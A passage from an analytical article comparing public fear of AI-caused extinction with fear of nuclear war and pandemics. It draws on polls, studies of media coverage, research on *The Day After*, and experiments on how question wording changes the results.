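|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2016 | Up to three causes | 38% | 5% |
| Britain, February 2022 | Up to three causes | 61% | 7% |
| United States, April 2023 | Each threat rated separately | 66% | 46% |
| Britain, 2023 | Up to three causes | 55% | 17% |
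| United States, August 2025 | Up to three causes | 55% | 16% |
| United States, September 2025 | Up to three causes | 51% | 12% |

All of these results are more than a year old, so AI may have gained on nuclear war since. In both American rankings of 2025, it trailed by 39 points. The biggest sudden change in YouGov's British series was the 18-point rise for nuclear war after the invasion of Ukraine. If September's warnings raised AI's share in the United States by as much, it would have gone from about 14% to about 32%, level with climate change and ahead of a pandemic, but still some 20 points behind nuclear war. To take first place, AI would need a rise more than twice that large, or nuclear war's share would have to fall sharply at the same time, which the war with Iran makes unlikely.

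The gap is smaller when people rate each threat separately, so AI has a better chance of catching up on that measure. But even among liberals, only 61% were concerned about AI in September 2026, compared with 66% of all Americans who were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity in 2023. Among conservatives, 44% were concerned about AI. Unless fear of nuclear extinction has fallen considerably since 2023, AI is still behind, and answers to YouGov's questions about experiencing a nuclear war showed little sign of such a fall between 2022 and 2025. AI may well have caught up with pandemics and climate change, which were only six or seven points ahead of it in 2023.

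Chapman University's yearly fear survey asks about AI's effects on politics and the economy. In the spring of 2026, months before the September warnings, Americans' fear of AI harming politics came just behind their fear of a world war. The same people rated both fears, so the two can be compared. But people who fear that a fake video will decide an election, or that a machine will take their job, may not fear that AI will cause human extinction.

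In the YouGov survey from that spring, 63% of respondents were very concerned about AI producing misleading fake video and audio, 56% about political propaganda, 45% about the loss of human jobs and 44% about the creation of harmful weapons. Only 18% were very concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. Fear of what AI might do to politics can therefore be about as common as fear of a world war, while fear of extinction from AI is much less common.

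A pollster could settle the matter by repeating either the 2023 ratings of nine threats or the three-choice ranking with the same wording. AI has probably become one of the main things Americans worry about, but they probably still see nuclear war as the most likely way for humanity to end.

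## How news and film have covered the three risks

The Independent reported that 2023 was the first year in which newspapers linked the apocalypse to AI more often than to nuclear war. Yet in YouGov's British poll that year, 55% of people picked nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction and only 17% picked AI. The amount of alarming coverage is therefore a poor guide to which threat people fear most. News and films may still help explain why a particular fear grows or fades.

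### One word over four decades

The Independent reported on what seems to be the only published count that covers nuclear war, disease and AI on one measure. The count covers newspaper articles about the apocalypse, sorted by the threat each one discussed. The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea* describes the results. Nuclear war dominated until the end of the Cold War. By the 1990s, climate and disease, about equally common, had overtaken it, and environmental threats led in the 2000s and 2010s. Because of Covid-19, newspapers then published almost three times as many articles about disease and the apocalypse in four years as in the whole previous decade. AI was practically absent until 2015.

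The count depends on a single word, "apocalypse". The search would miss any article that used only "Armageddon", President Biden's term in his October 2022 warning over Ukraine, but would include one that mocked the idea of an AI apocalypse. The disease category also combines natural outbreaks with engineered ones, as does the "pandemic" option in YouGov's polls.

Newspapers may also write more about crises of every kind than they used to. Norwegian SciTech News' *Increase in media coverage of crises but not in the number of crises* (2024) reports preliminary results from a computer analysis of The Times of London since 1785, which found that crisis coverage had grown but crises had not become more common. Comparing two threats in the same year is therefore more reliable than comparing one threat across several decades. Other researchers have counted different things, such as editorials,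 headlines or the share of AI articles that mention a given risk, so their figures can't be combined into one trend.

### Crises, outbreaks and warnings

Coverage of nuclear weapons mostly follows crises and hostile governments. Bergstrom (2015), in *Comparing Nuclear Threat Perceptions Among Policy Shapers and Opinion Makers*, counted 861 editorials on nuclear issues in four leading American newspapers between September 2001 and September 2013, or about one every three weeks for each paper. The same papers covered climate change more than twice as much. Over a third of the editorials were about Iran's nuclear programme. Fewer than a tenth were about nuclear terrorism, and hardly any were about a war between India and Pakistan, although experts often call South Asia the most likely place for a nuclear conflict. The United States' own arsenal was the subject of 8% of the editorials but 21%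 of the articles in foreign-policy journals.

Editorials are a small part of a newspaper and few people read them, but the pattern resembles the polls, in which Americans worry more about governments they distrust than about the size of arsenals. The resemblance is inexact, since Iran received more editorials than North Korea, while in 2013 Americans were equally likely to call each country's nuclear programme a critical threat.

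Attention to a crisis can fall sharply within weeks. Researchers searched the websites of 22 Italian newspapers for headlines about the war in Ukraine. They found 921 in the two weeks after Putin put his nuclear forces on alert, 355 in the first half of May 2022 and 127 in the first half of July. Words expressing fear were about twice as common in the earliest headlines as in the later ones. Italians' Google searches for "nuclear war" had fallen to a fifth of their peak by mid-April. Beliefs about the risk changed much more slowly, at least in Britain, where the share of people who picked nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction fell by only six percentage points in 15 months.

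Pandemic coverage rises with outbreaks, as it did in 2020. Newspapers have had fewer occasions to write about engineered pandemics, because the anthrax letters were a small attack and nobody has proved that Covid-19 came from a laboratory. Reporters can also write about them when scientists publish or argue about an alarming experiment, but no published count seems to separate such stories from those about ordinary disease.

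AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so stories about AI catastrophe are usually prompted by a warning. The open letter and the extinction statement of 2023 gave reporters a date, a short text and famous names to quote, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 did much the same. Warnings have sometimes prompted nuclear news too. In October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan announced the theory of nuclear winter in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, more than a month before his team's paper appeared in a scientific journal. Powell notes that Sagan had hired a public relations firm, which recruited artists to paint the frozen Earth and set up a satellite link with Soviet scientists.

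### AI before and after ChatGPT

An analysis of New York Times articles about AI from 1956 to 2018 found no bias towards negative stories, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024). That paper compares coverage before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Its clearest finding is that the number of articles about AI increased greatly, including at outlets that had rarely mentioned it.

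The number of articles about a risk can matter more than their tone. Suppose 5% of a newspaper's articles about AI mention a danger to humanity. If the newspaper goes from publishing 100 articles about AI a year to 1,000, it will print 50 of these warnings instead of 5. Its coverage would be no more negative on average, but a reader who skims the news would be far more likely to come across a warning.

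Only a minority of the coverage of AI's risks is about extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted the risks in news from 27 countries into six categories. Risks to society were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, harmful content and effects on people's thinking. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of environmental ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that countries differed significantly in how often their news covered every type of risk except privacy and security.

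North American news is also more cautionary than news from elsewhere. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), published in October, found that North American stories about AI emphasised caution more strongly than innovation or collaboration, and warned against mistaking this for a global consensus. The long-running polls on AI and extinction are American and British, so they may partly measure a reaction to an unusually worried press. Attention to AI surged in September 2026, but nobody seems to have published a count of AI stories for that month.

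### Comparing AI to the bomb

People who warn about AI often compare it to nuclear weapons. In 2023, while promoting his film *Oppenheimer*, Christopher Nolan said that leading AI researchers were calling this period their "Oppenheimer moment". OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most powerful systems might eventually need an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The extinction statement of May 2023 mentioned nuclear war and pandemics in the same sentence as AI.

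Comparing an unfamiliar danger to nuclear weapons is useful to campaigners because it makes the danger seem serious but manageable. Readers already know that nuclear war could kill enormous numbers of people and that rival governments have still agreed to limits and inspections.

Some journalists and editors think talk of an AI catastrophe gives a speculative danger the standing of a proven one. *Big bang, low bar* describes two examples from 2023. *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and the Washington Post called extinction from AI "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. Some critics cited in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) complain that such talk serves technology companies.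 A company can seem more important if people think its product might end the world than if they think it sells a useful but flawed chatbot.

Nuclear weapons need scarce materials and large plants that inspectors can find, whereas anyone who obtains the files of a trained AI model can copy them. A bomb has one purpose, while the same AI system may write software, diagnose illnesses and help a criminal. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons therefore works fairly well for describing the scale of the feared harm, but badly for explaining how it would happen and how governments could prevent it. The comparison also doesn't show how likely the harm is. Nobody seems to have tested the 2023 statement with and without the words about pandemics and nuclear war, so it is unknown whether the comparison makes people more afraid of AI.

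### What *The Day After* changed

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, is the best-studied film that many people expected to change minds. Surveys from the time mostly contradict the claim by Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, that the film played "a major role in shaping American public opinion" (*Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after “The Day After”*, 2018).

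Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random national samples on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, some before the film and some after it. Views on nuclear war and defence did not shift. Support for President Reagan rose, although the film's opponents had expected it to damage his policies. Little else could have changed within a few hours, so this design isolates the film's effect well, but it can't detect opinions that people formed over the following weeks.

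Fiske cites 14 papers that looked for an effect of *The Day After* on people's nuclear policy preferences, with follow-ups as late as several months after the broadcast. None found one. People did think about nuclear war more, and they became more pessimistic about shelters, food, medical care and their own survival if one happened. People who had not watched the film also thought about nuclear war more, so the publicity seems to have mattered more than the film. This increased attention to nuclear war faded after several weeks.

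Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, argued that polls about government policy had missed a substantial effect of the television film *The Day After*. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people felt more passive about nuclear war, were less confident that their own political actions could help prevent it, and had less desire to survive it. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to do something about it, especially if they had watched the film.

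Most of those findings are compatible with Fiske's, because someone can become gloomier about nuclear war without changing their mind about missiles. But Schofield and Pavelchak also found changes in how likely people thought a war was, and Fiske's review found essentially none. Their survey had no group that missed both the film and the publicity, so other events could have influenced the results. For example, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in Europe three days after the broadcast, which was itself alarming. In the *Time* polls, the share of Americans who worried a lot about nuclear war barely changed between September and December.

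The film also frightened people less than experts had predicted. Psychiatrists had suggested that nobody should watch it alone, and activist doctors had cleared their schedules for the next day, but the hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls (Overpeck, *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’*, 2012). Many news reports opened with distraught viewers even when they described just as many calm ones. Researchers who telephoned a random sample of parents the following night found that older children had been more upset than younger ones, but that the film was "not very upsetting overall" (*Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film*, 1986).

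President Reagan later wrote that the film had left him "greatly depressed". Overpeck finds no immediate effect on his foreign policy, and Reagan went ahead with placing new missiles in Europe.

In February 1987 the same network broadcast *Amerika*, a series about life under Soviet occupation, which critics on the left expected to inflame opinion. It barely changed opinion either. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987) reports that before the series, 45% of a sample thought the United States spent too much on its military, and afterwards 42% of those who had watched it thought so.

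The nearest recent equivalent is Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025), in which American officials have less than 20 minutes to respond to a nuclear missile of unknown origin. Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after survey of its audience. YouGov started a survey about nuclear war six days after the film reached Netflix and found that slightly fewer Americans were concerned about experiencing one than in March 2022. But the two polls were more than three years apart, and Trump announced a return to nuclear testing in the same week, so they can't isolate the film's effect.

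### Newspapers and causes of death

Newspapers might gradually influence people's sense of danger by choosing which deaths to report. In the 1970s, psychologists tested this idea with ordinary causes of death, for which the true figures are known. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), people estimated how often various causes killed Americans. They overestimated rare causes, underestimated common ones, and exaggerated dramatic causes such as homicide compared with less dramatic ones that killed as many people.

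In 1979, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared newspaper coverage with death statistics. Diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicides did, but the papers carried about three times as many articles about homicides, according to a passage quoted in *Charting Death*. Per death, homicides received nearly 3,000 times as many articles as diseases, and the homicide articles were more than twice as long.

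Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from* compared causes of death in the United States with coverage by the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. According to the summary in FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025), homicides and drug overdoses get a far larger share of coverage than of deaths, while heart disease and cancer get a far smaller one. Editors can reasonably defend this, since news is supposed to be about what is unusual.

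The 1978 study found that readers' mistakes about how often different causes of death occur were statistically associated with how newspapers covered those causes. This fits the idea that people judge a danger by how easily they can recall examples. But editors and readers may both find murder more gripping than diabetes, in which case both would exaggerate it even if newspapers had no influence on readers. The evidence also concerns deaths that happen every day. Nuclear wars and AI catastrophes have no true annual rate against which to check the public's estimates, so the finding applies to those risks only by analogy.

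### Experiments with AI news

The best evidence on AI comes from Hoes and Gilardi, who ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, of whom 1,500 were in Britain and the rest in the United States. They randomly assigned people to read nothing or to read five headlines with short introductions about one of three subjects: AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the three sets would differ in subject but not in style.

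Hoes and Gilardi found that the extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up by a point. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, it rose by 0.31 points, but this was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The effect is probably real but small, even though participants saw five alarming headlines in a row, which is more than most readers see.

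The experiments mainly tested whether stories about extinction distract people from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The second experiment hinted that they might. People who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

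That is fairly strong evidence that reading about extinction does not make individuals care less about bias or unemployment. But the critics' complaint is also about institutions. A newspaper that gives its front page to extinction can't give it to a discriminatory hiring system, and a legislature has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists funding, expertise and regulatory attention among the questions the experiments leave open. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked for signs of distraction outside the laboratory and concluded that the claim was largely unsupported, because attention to present harms had held steady or grown while talk of extinction spread. But there is no way to observe whether that attention would have grown faster without such talk.

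News about extinction may still do little to make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that extinction warnings have not mobilised the public in a lasting way, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They studied what engages the public, so their argument is compatible with the small effect on belief that Hoes and Gilardi found.

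*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event where Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction and Kestin presented counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) gave the same answer both times. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. There was no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to attend and was already worried, so the public might react quite differently.

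The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of the risk of human extinction, surveys 300 American adults, recruited online, and asks them to name, without prompting, the three events most likely to cause it within 100 years. The share who mentioned AI, robots or computers rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. The group calls the method rough, but the overall rise is too large to be due to chance if the samples are comparable.

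The timing of that rise is surprising because awareness rose by only three points, well within sampling error, between the second and third surveys, when the extinction statement was published and covered worldwide. Either the statement had little effect on respondents or its effect had faded by the following April. The latest figure is also higher than the 12% to 16% of Americans who picked AI from YouGov's lists in 2025, even though a list should remind people of AI. Awareness may have grown since those polls, or online volunteers may know more about AI than most people.

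### Whether coverage leads or follows

When coverage and concern rise together, the news may be frightening people, editors may be responding to readers' existing fears, or events may be driving both. Studies that only compare amounts of coverage with levels of fear can't show which. For example, people's sense of the risk from genetically modified food has risen and fallen with the volume of news about it, which fits all three explanations. Mueller's Cold War study gives better evidence about timing, because the front pages of the previous two months helped predict whether Americans expected a world war. But those front pages reported what the two governments had done, so events may still have driven both the coverage and the fear.

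Hoes and Gilardi's experiments assigned headlines at random, so readers' existing fears could not affect which ones they saw. The experiments therefore show that coverage can raise fear of AI, at least for the few minutes between reading and answering. Crossen and colleagues found no such effect on views of nuclear war. Their surveys rule out the reverse explanation almost as well, because public concern could not have changed the broadcast time that evening.

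The history of *The Day After* suggests that fear also creates an audience. According to Overpeck, the executive who proposed the film got the idea from *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about a nuclear power plant. The share of Americans who thought nuclear war likely peaked in 1982, before *The Day After* aired, so the film can't have caused that peak. Tens of millions more people watched it than expected, partly because of weeks of argument between people who already cared about the arms race.

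In September 2026, news coverage and polling influenced each other. Coxon's warning was in the news before pollsters asked about it, and within days the poll results were making headlines, including one that called most Americans "terrified" of AI.

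## How the wording of a question changes the ranking

In April 2023, two pollsters asked Americans about the end of humanity and got very different results for AI. YouGov asked people to rate nine threats separately, and 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons and 46% about AI. Ten days later, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults to choose the single most likely cause of extinction from a list, and 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. Opinion can't have changed that much in ten days, so most of the difference must come from the questions.

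### One choice from a list

Asking people to choose only one cause lowered the figure for pandemics almost as much as the figure for AI. In YouGov's ratings, 53% were concerned about a pandemic ending humanity, but only 8% of the Rethink Priorities sample chose a pandemic as the most likely cause.

The order changed as well as the percentages. When people had to choose one cause, asteroids ranked above both pandemics and AI, but in YouGov's ratings only 37% were concerned about an asteroid, fewer than were concerned about either of the others. Within YouGov's survey, more people were concerned about AI than about asteroids, but more said an asteroid was likely to end humanity than said the same of AI.

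Neither pollster set a time limit on these questions, which may explain the responses about asteroids. A giant impact is a sensible answer over hundreds of millions of years, and few people worry about something so distant. It is a poor answer for the near future. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the chance of an asteroid causing human extinction is about one in a million.

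### Three causes from memory

Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults what was most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and gave them three blank spaces for their answers instead of a list of options. Climate change came first (58%), followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%), cosmic events such as asteroids (25%), natural disasters (10%) and AI (9%).

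When YouGov offered Britons a list in 2023, nuclear war led climate change by 55% to 38%. Climate change ranked above nuclear war when Elsey and Moss had people write their own answers, but that result depends on how they sorted the answers. They put "nuclear war" in one category and "World War Three" in another, although people who wrote either were probably picturing the same thing. When they combined the two categories, war came first with 75%, and climate change and other environmental problems together came second with 65%. They also counted man-made pandemics separately from other pandemics.

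Far fewer people named AI when they had no list to choose from. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 17% of Britons picked AI from a list, almost twice the share who named it unprompted in Elsey and Moss's survey a year later. These figures understate the gap, because about 90% of Elsey and Moss's respondents named three causes, while YouGov's chose about two on average. As a share of all answers, climate change got roughly a fifth in both surveys, but AI fell from about 8% to about 3%.

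Elsey and Moss suggest two explanations. People may find extinction from AI plausible when a pollster mentions it but not think of it themselves. Or they may think of it but worry about looking silly, and seeing it on a list would reassure them that it is an acceptable answer. Rethink Priorities had looked for such embarrassment in its American survey by asking people to guess how many others thought AI extinction at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. Some people may have been hiding their views, or respondents may have overestimated how worried others were.

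| Survey | Format | Nuclear war or weapons | A pandemic | AI | Nuclear ÷ AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, April 2023 (YouGov) | Each threat rated separately | 66% | 53% | 46% | 1.4 |
| United States, April 2023 (Rethink Priorities) | One choice from a list | 42% | 8% | 4% | 10.5 |
| Britain, 2023 (YouGov) | Up to three from a list | 55% | 29% | 17% | 3.2 |
| Britain, 2024 (Elsey and Moss) | Three in their own words | 42% | 37% | 9% | 4.7 |

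Nuclear war ranks ahead of AI in every row, but its figure ranges from less than 1.5 times AI's to more than ten times. A campaigner could make AI look like a rival to nuclear war by quoting the first row, or like a fringe concern by quoting the second.

Limited space can also create misleading differences between groups. In the British survey, voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to mention AI more than other voters did, which puzzled Elsey and Moss because the party's manifesto did not mention it. Reform voters were much less likely to mention climate change, so more of them had a space left for something less obvious. Asking people to rate each threat separately would show whether Reform voters really worry more about AI.

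### Counting who is aware

The Existential Risk Observatory asks Americans almost the same question, but uses it to measure awareness of the risk from AI. It counts people as aware if they mention AI, robots or computers, but not if they write only "technology". Awareness on this measure more than tripled after 2022, to 24%, and the Observatory has since reported 34%.

The measure probably understates how many people have heard of the risk from AI because, as critics point out, someone may know the arguments well and still consider three other things likelier. The Observatory replies that this can't matter much, since hardly anyone has three other serious worries about extinction. But nearly everyone in the British survey named three causes, and climate change, nuclear war and pandemics would be enough to fill the spaces. Some people presumably wrote down whatever came to mind to complete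 the form, but a person with AI in fourth place would still count as unaware.

Another objection is that people with very different beliefs can give the same list. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible and someone who expects it within 20 years could both write "nuclear war, climate change, AI". The Observatory accepts this but has found that asking for probabilities is worse, because many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they showed no sign of seeing AI as a threat. The two methods usually produced similar trends, though, which is a good reason to trust the rise more than the 24% or 34% figures themselves.

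### "A technology" and AI by name

People can also become more concerned when a question is more specific, even though a broader question covers more risks and should produce a higher figure. In early 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. A month later, 45% were concerned about AI doing so, and in 2023, 66% had been concerned about nuclear weapons.

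Many respondents may have been thinking of their phones, since the survey also covered social media, sleep and attention spans, but that can't be the whole explanation. In the same survey, 19% said that a technology was already more intelligent than people, while only 10% said this about AI in April. The question about technology should get the higher percentage because technology includes AI, and here it did, so respondents were not thinking only of smartphones.

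Extinction may be different because people have to imagine how it would happen. Someone asked about "a technology" ending humanity has to work out which technology and how, and many won't bother. The words "nuclear weapons" bring a scenario to mind immediately, as does "AI" for anyone who has seen a film about killer robots. This would also explain why YouGov's respondents in 2023 were more concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity than about humanity ending in general.

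### Believing in extinction and voting on something else

In the poll for The Argument that Jain reported in June 2026, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two political issues.

According to Jain, 25% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not rank it as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both. AI was therefore a top issue for about 7% of the people who expected extinction and about 5% of everyone else. Rounding could shift both figures by a few points, but expecting extinction seems to have made hardly any difference to whether people treated AI as a political priority. Most of those who did prioritise it must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

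Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He compares it to abortion. Polls had long found that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. The comparison works for unemployment or a serious accident, but less well for extinction, because nobody could vote after experiencing it. A smaller disaster would have to change opinion first.

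Climate change also scores low when people are asked to name issues themselves. In the week after that poll, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters to name the most important political issue in their own words. The economy got 32%, Iran 10%, war 4% and climate change 1%, and AI did not have a category. Yet about a third of Americans in YouGov's 2025 polls had picked climate change as a likely cause of extinction, so a low score on this kind of question does not prove that people don't believe in a danger.

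The warnings of September 2026 do not seem to have changed voters' priorities much. At the end of October, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led the list in Gallup polling reported in Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) described an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs were well ahead of AI, and another poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. People can firmly oppose something nearby and visible while giving little thought to the larger danger.

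In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects on themselves and society, and found the same lack of urgency. Only 28% worried a fair amount or more, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. The researchers thought YouGov's word "concerned" was ambiguous, because a respondent could use it to mean that extinction from AI was probable, that it would be terrible, or that the thought of it kept them awake. Whether people expected AI to do more harm than good was also more closely related to their daily worry than whether they expected extinction. This fits the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which existential risk did worst with every demographic group and risks to jobs and children did best.

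### When people have to give a number

Asking for a probability should remove most of these ambiguities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament for superforecasters, also surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, 2% for extinction caused by AI and 2% for extinction caused by nuclear war. At that time, before ChatGPT, AI was far behind nuclear war in every YouGov ranking.

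The tie may not mean much, because people who think in round numbers will give many different risks the same low percentage. The tie also depended on the deadline in the question. For extinction by 2030, the median estimate was 1% for nuclear war and 0.001% for AI. The graduates apparently saw nuclear war as an existing danger and AI as one that would take time to arrive, so the choice of year could put nuclear war far ahead of AI or level with it.

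The institute then questioned the same sample using a different method. It showed people ten example probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

| Median estimate, by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, after examples |
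|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. The estimate for extinction from any cause this century fell by a factor of 750,000, from about 5% to less than 1 in 10 million. When a change of method moves an answer this far, the survey may not be measuring a belief at all.

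The institute's test combined examples of rare events with a switch from percentages to odds, so it can't show which mattered more. Percentages push people towards numbers between 1 and 99. The examples push people towards smaller probabilities, and the median answers were slightly less likely than the rarest example. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing the same rare events as percentages, or by asking for odds after giving more common examples, such as the roll of a die.

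The institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about follow-up work on the tournament, says that people mostly treat very small risks as zero but give one too much weight once somebody asks about it. If so, some of the alarm reported in any poll about extinction comes from asking the question.

### Extinct or wiped out

Some changes of wording make little difference. In July 2018 an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, asked 395 Americans online to estimate the chance that humans would "go extinct" or "be wiped out". Answers to the two versions did not differ significantly, and the combined medians were 1% for the next 50 years, 5% for 100 years and 20% for 500. Answers varied so much that the test could only have detected a fairly large effect. If the groups were equal in size, it could have missed a difference of about four percentage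 points in the average 100-year estimate.

The 2018 test was meant to explain why earlier surveys disagreed. In one of those surveys, Randle and Eckersley asked about being "wiped out", and 24% of people in four English-speaking countries put the chance within 100 years at 50% or more. Only 13% did in the 2018 test. The difference is more likely due to the answer scale than to the verb. The lowest option in Randle and Eckersley's survey was 1 in 100, labelled "no chance, almost no chance", so nobody could give a smaller number.

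Even identical questions can produce very different medians. In several online studies in 2017, Spencer Greenberg got a median of 1% from one sample of more than 200 people and 0.00001% from another. A median can jump like this when about half the sample chooses something close to zero and the other half chooses 1% or more, because a few answers then determine which group the median falls in. The 2018 answers were split in a similar way. For the next 50 years, 34% of people typed 0%, 19% typed 1%, and only 5% gave anything in between.

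### Guesses and beliefs

Rethink Priorities warned that surveys on such an unfamiliar subject may collect "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot. Two surveys provide good evidence for this. About 49 of the 395 people in the 2018 test volunteered that they rarely or never thought about human extinction. The college graduates surveyed in 2022 gave a median extinction date of 2500 but expected only 9 billion more people to be born, which would take about 70 years at the current rate of about 130 million births a year. Williams, writing with the institute, called the second figure overly pessimistic even if humanity did end in 2500. Medians from two questions need not match perfectly, but these imply extinction dates that are centuries apart.

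However, the 2018 respondents felt they were doing more than guessing. Their median confidence in their 100-year estimates was 65 out of 100, and many said they were completely sure. Their confidence doesn't make the estimates right, but it suggests that they were trying to express some attitude, even if they had no probability in mind.

The wording of a question changes the ranking of threats less than it changes the numerical estimates. Nuclear war ranked above AI whether people rated threats, chose one, chose three or wrote down their own, and Elsey and Moss found their order "remarkably consistent" with YouGov's. In the institute's odds test, the estimates fell sharply, but the median for AI was still about half the median for extinction from any cause, compared with two-fifths before. People answering at random would not have kept these proportions so similar.

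A stable ranking may reflect familiarity rather than careful thought. Everyone has heard of nuclear war, and respondents may put it first because it comes to mind easily. The order is also stable mainly at the ends of the list. Climate change and nuclear war swap places depending on how researchers sort the answers, and asteroids, pandemics and AI change places depending on the question format. Polls are therefore good evidence that more people see nuclear war than AI as a likely cause of human extinction, and repeated polls with the same wording are fair evidence of a trend. Numerical estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, such as 2% or 1 in 30 million, depend more on the questionnaire than on what the public believes.

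## Who fears which risk: party, age, religion and country

Nuclear war divides Americans by party less than pandemics or AI do. When YouGov asked Americans in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of extinction, Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to choose nuclear war. They differed sharply on pandemics and slightly on AI.

| Among the most likely causes of extinction | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
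|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 56% | 53% | 55% |
| A pandemic | 35% | 24% | 19% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 19% | 22% | 25% |
| Robots or AI | 12% | 18% | 18% |
| A religious apocalypse | 5% | 11% | 19% |

### Party, pandemics and the limit of three choices

The sample included 406 Democrats and 286 Republicans. After adjusting for weighting, chance could produce a gap between the parties of about 9 points on pandemics and 7 on AI. The 16-point gap on pandemics is therefore almost certainly real, but the 6-point gap on AI may be due to chance.

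Republicans may also have picked AI more often than Democrats just because respondents were limited to three choices. More than half of Democrats used one on climate change, which few Republicans did, so Republicans had more choices left for other risks. Apart from nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, Republicans made 111 choices per 100 people and Democrats made 73. AI got about 16% of those choices in both parties.

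Covid-19 probably explains much of the gap on pandemics, since the American parties fought over masks, vaccines and school closures. In Britain, where the argument over Covid-19 was less partisan, Conservative and Labour voters were equally likely to pick a pandemic in 2022. Race may explain a small part of the American gap. Among Black respondents, 39% picked a pandemic, compared with 25% of white respondents. Black Americans mostly vote Democratic, and they had died of Covid-19 at a higher rate than white Americans.

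### Why liberals became more worried about AI

YouGov found that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 44%. Both groups had watched AI improve and heard many of the same warnings, so AI's progress alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried.

Distrust of AI does not explain the difference between the parties well. In YouGov's survey of spring 2026, 24% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans trusted AI at least a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 47% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans trusted it to provide accurate information. Differences that small could be due to chance. Democrats were more likely to call themselves skeptical about advances in AI (45% against 30%), but people can be skeptical because they think the technology is overrated.

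Liberals may instead distrust the people who build AI. A Quinnipiac University poll found in September 2026 that 24% of Americans had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 74% had little or none. Distrust that widespread can't be confined to liberals, who make up about a quarter of the population. Distrust may have grown more among liberals than among others, but the published results don't break the answers down by party or include an earlier figure for comparison.

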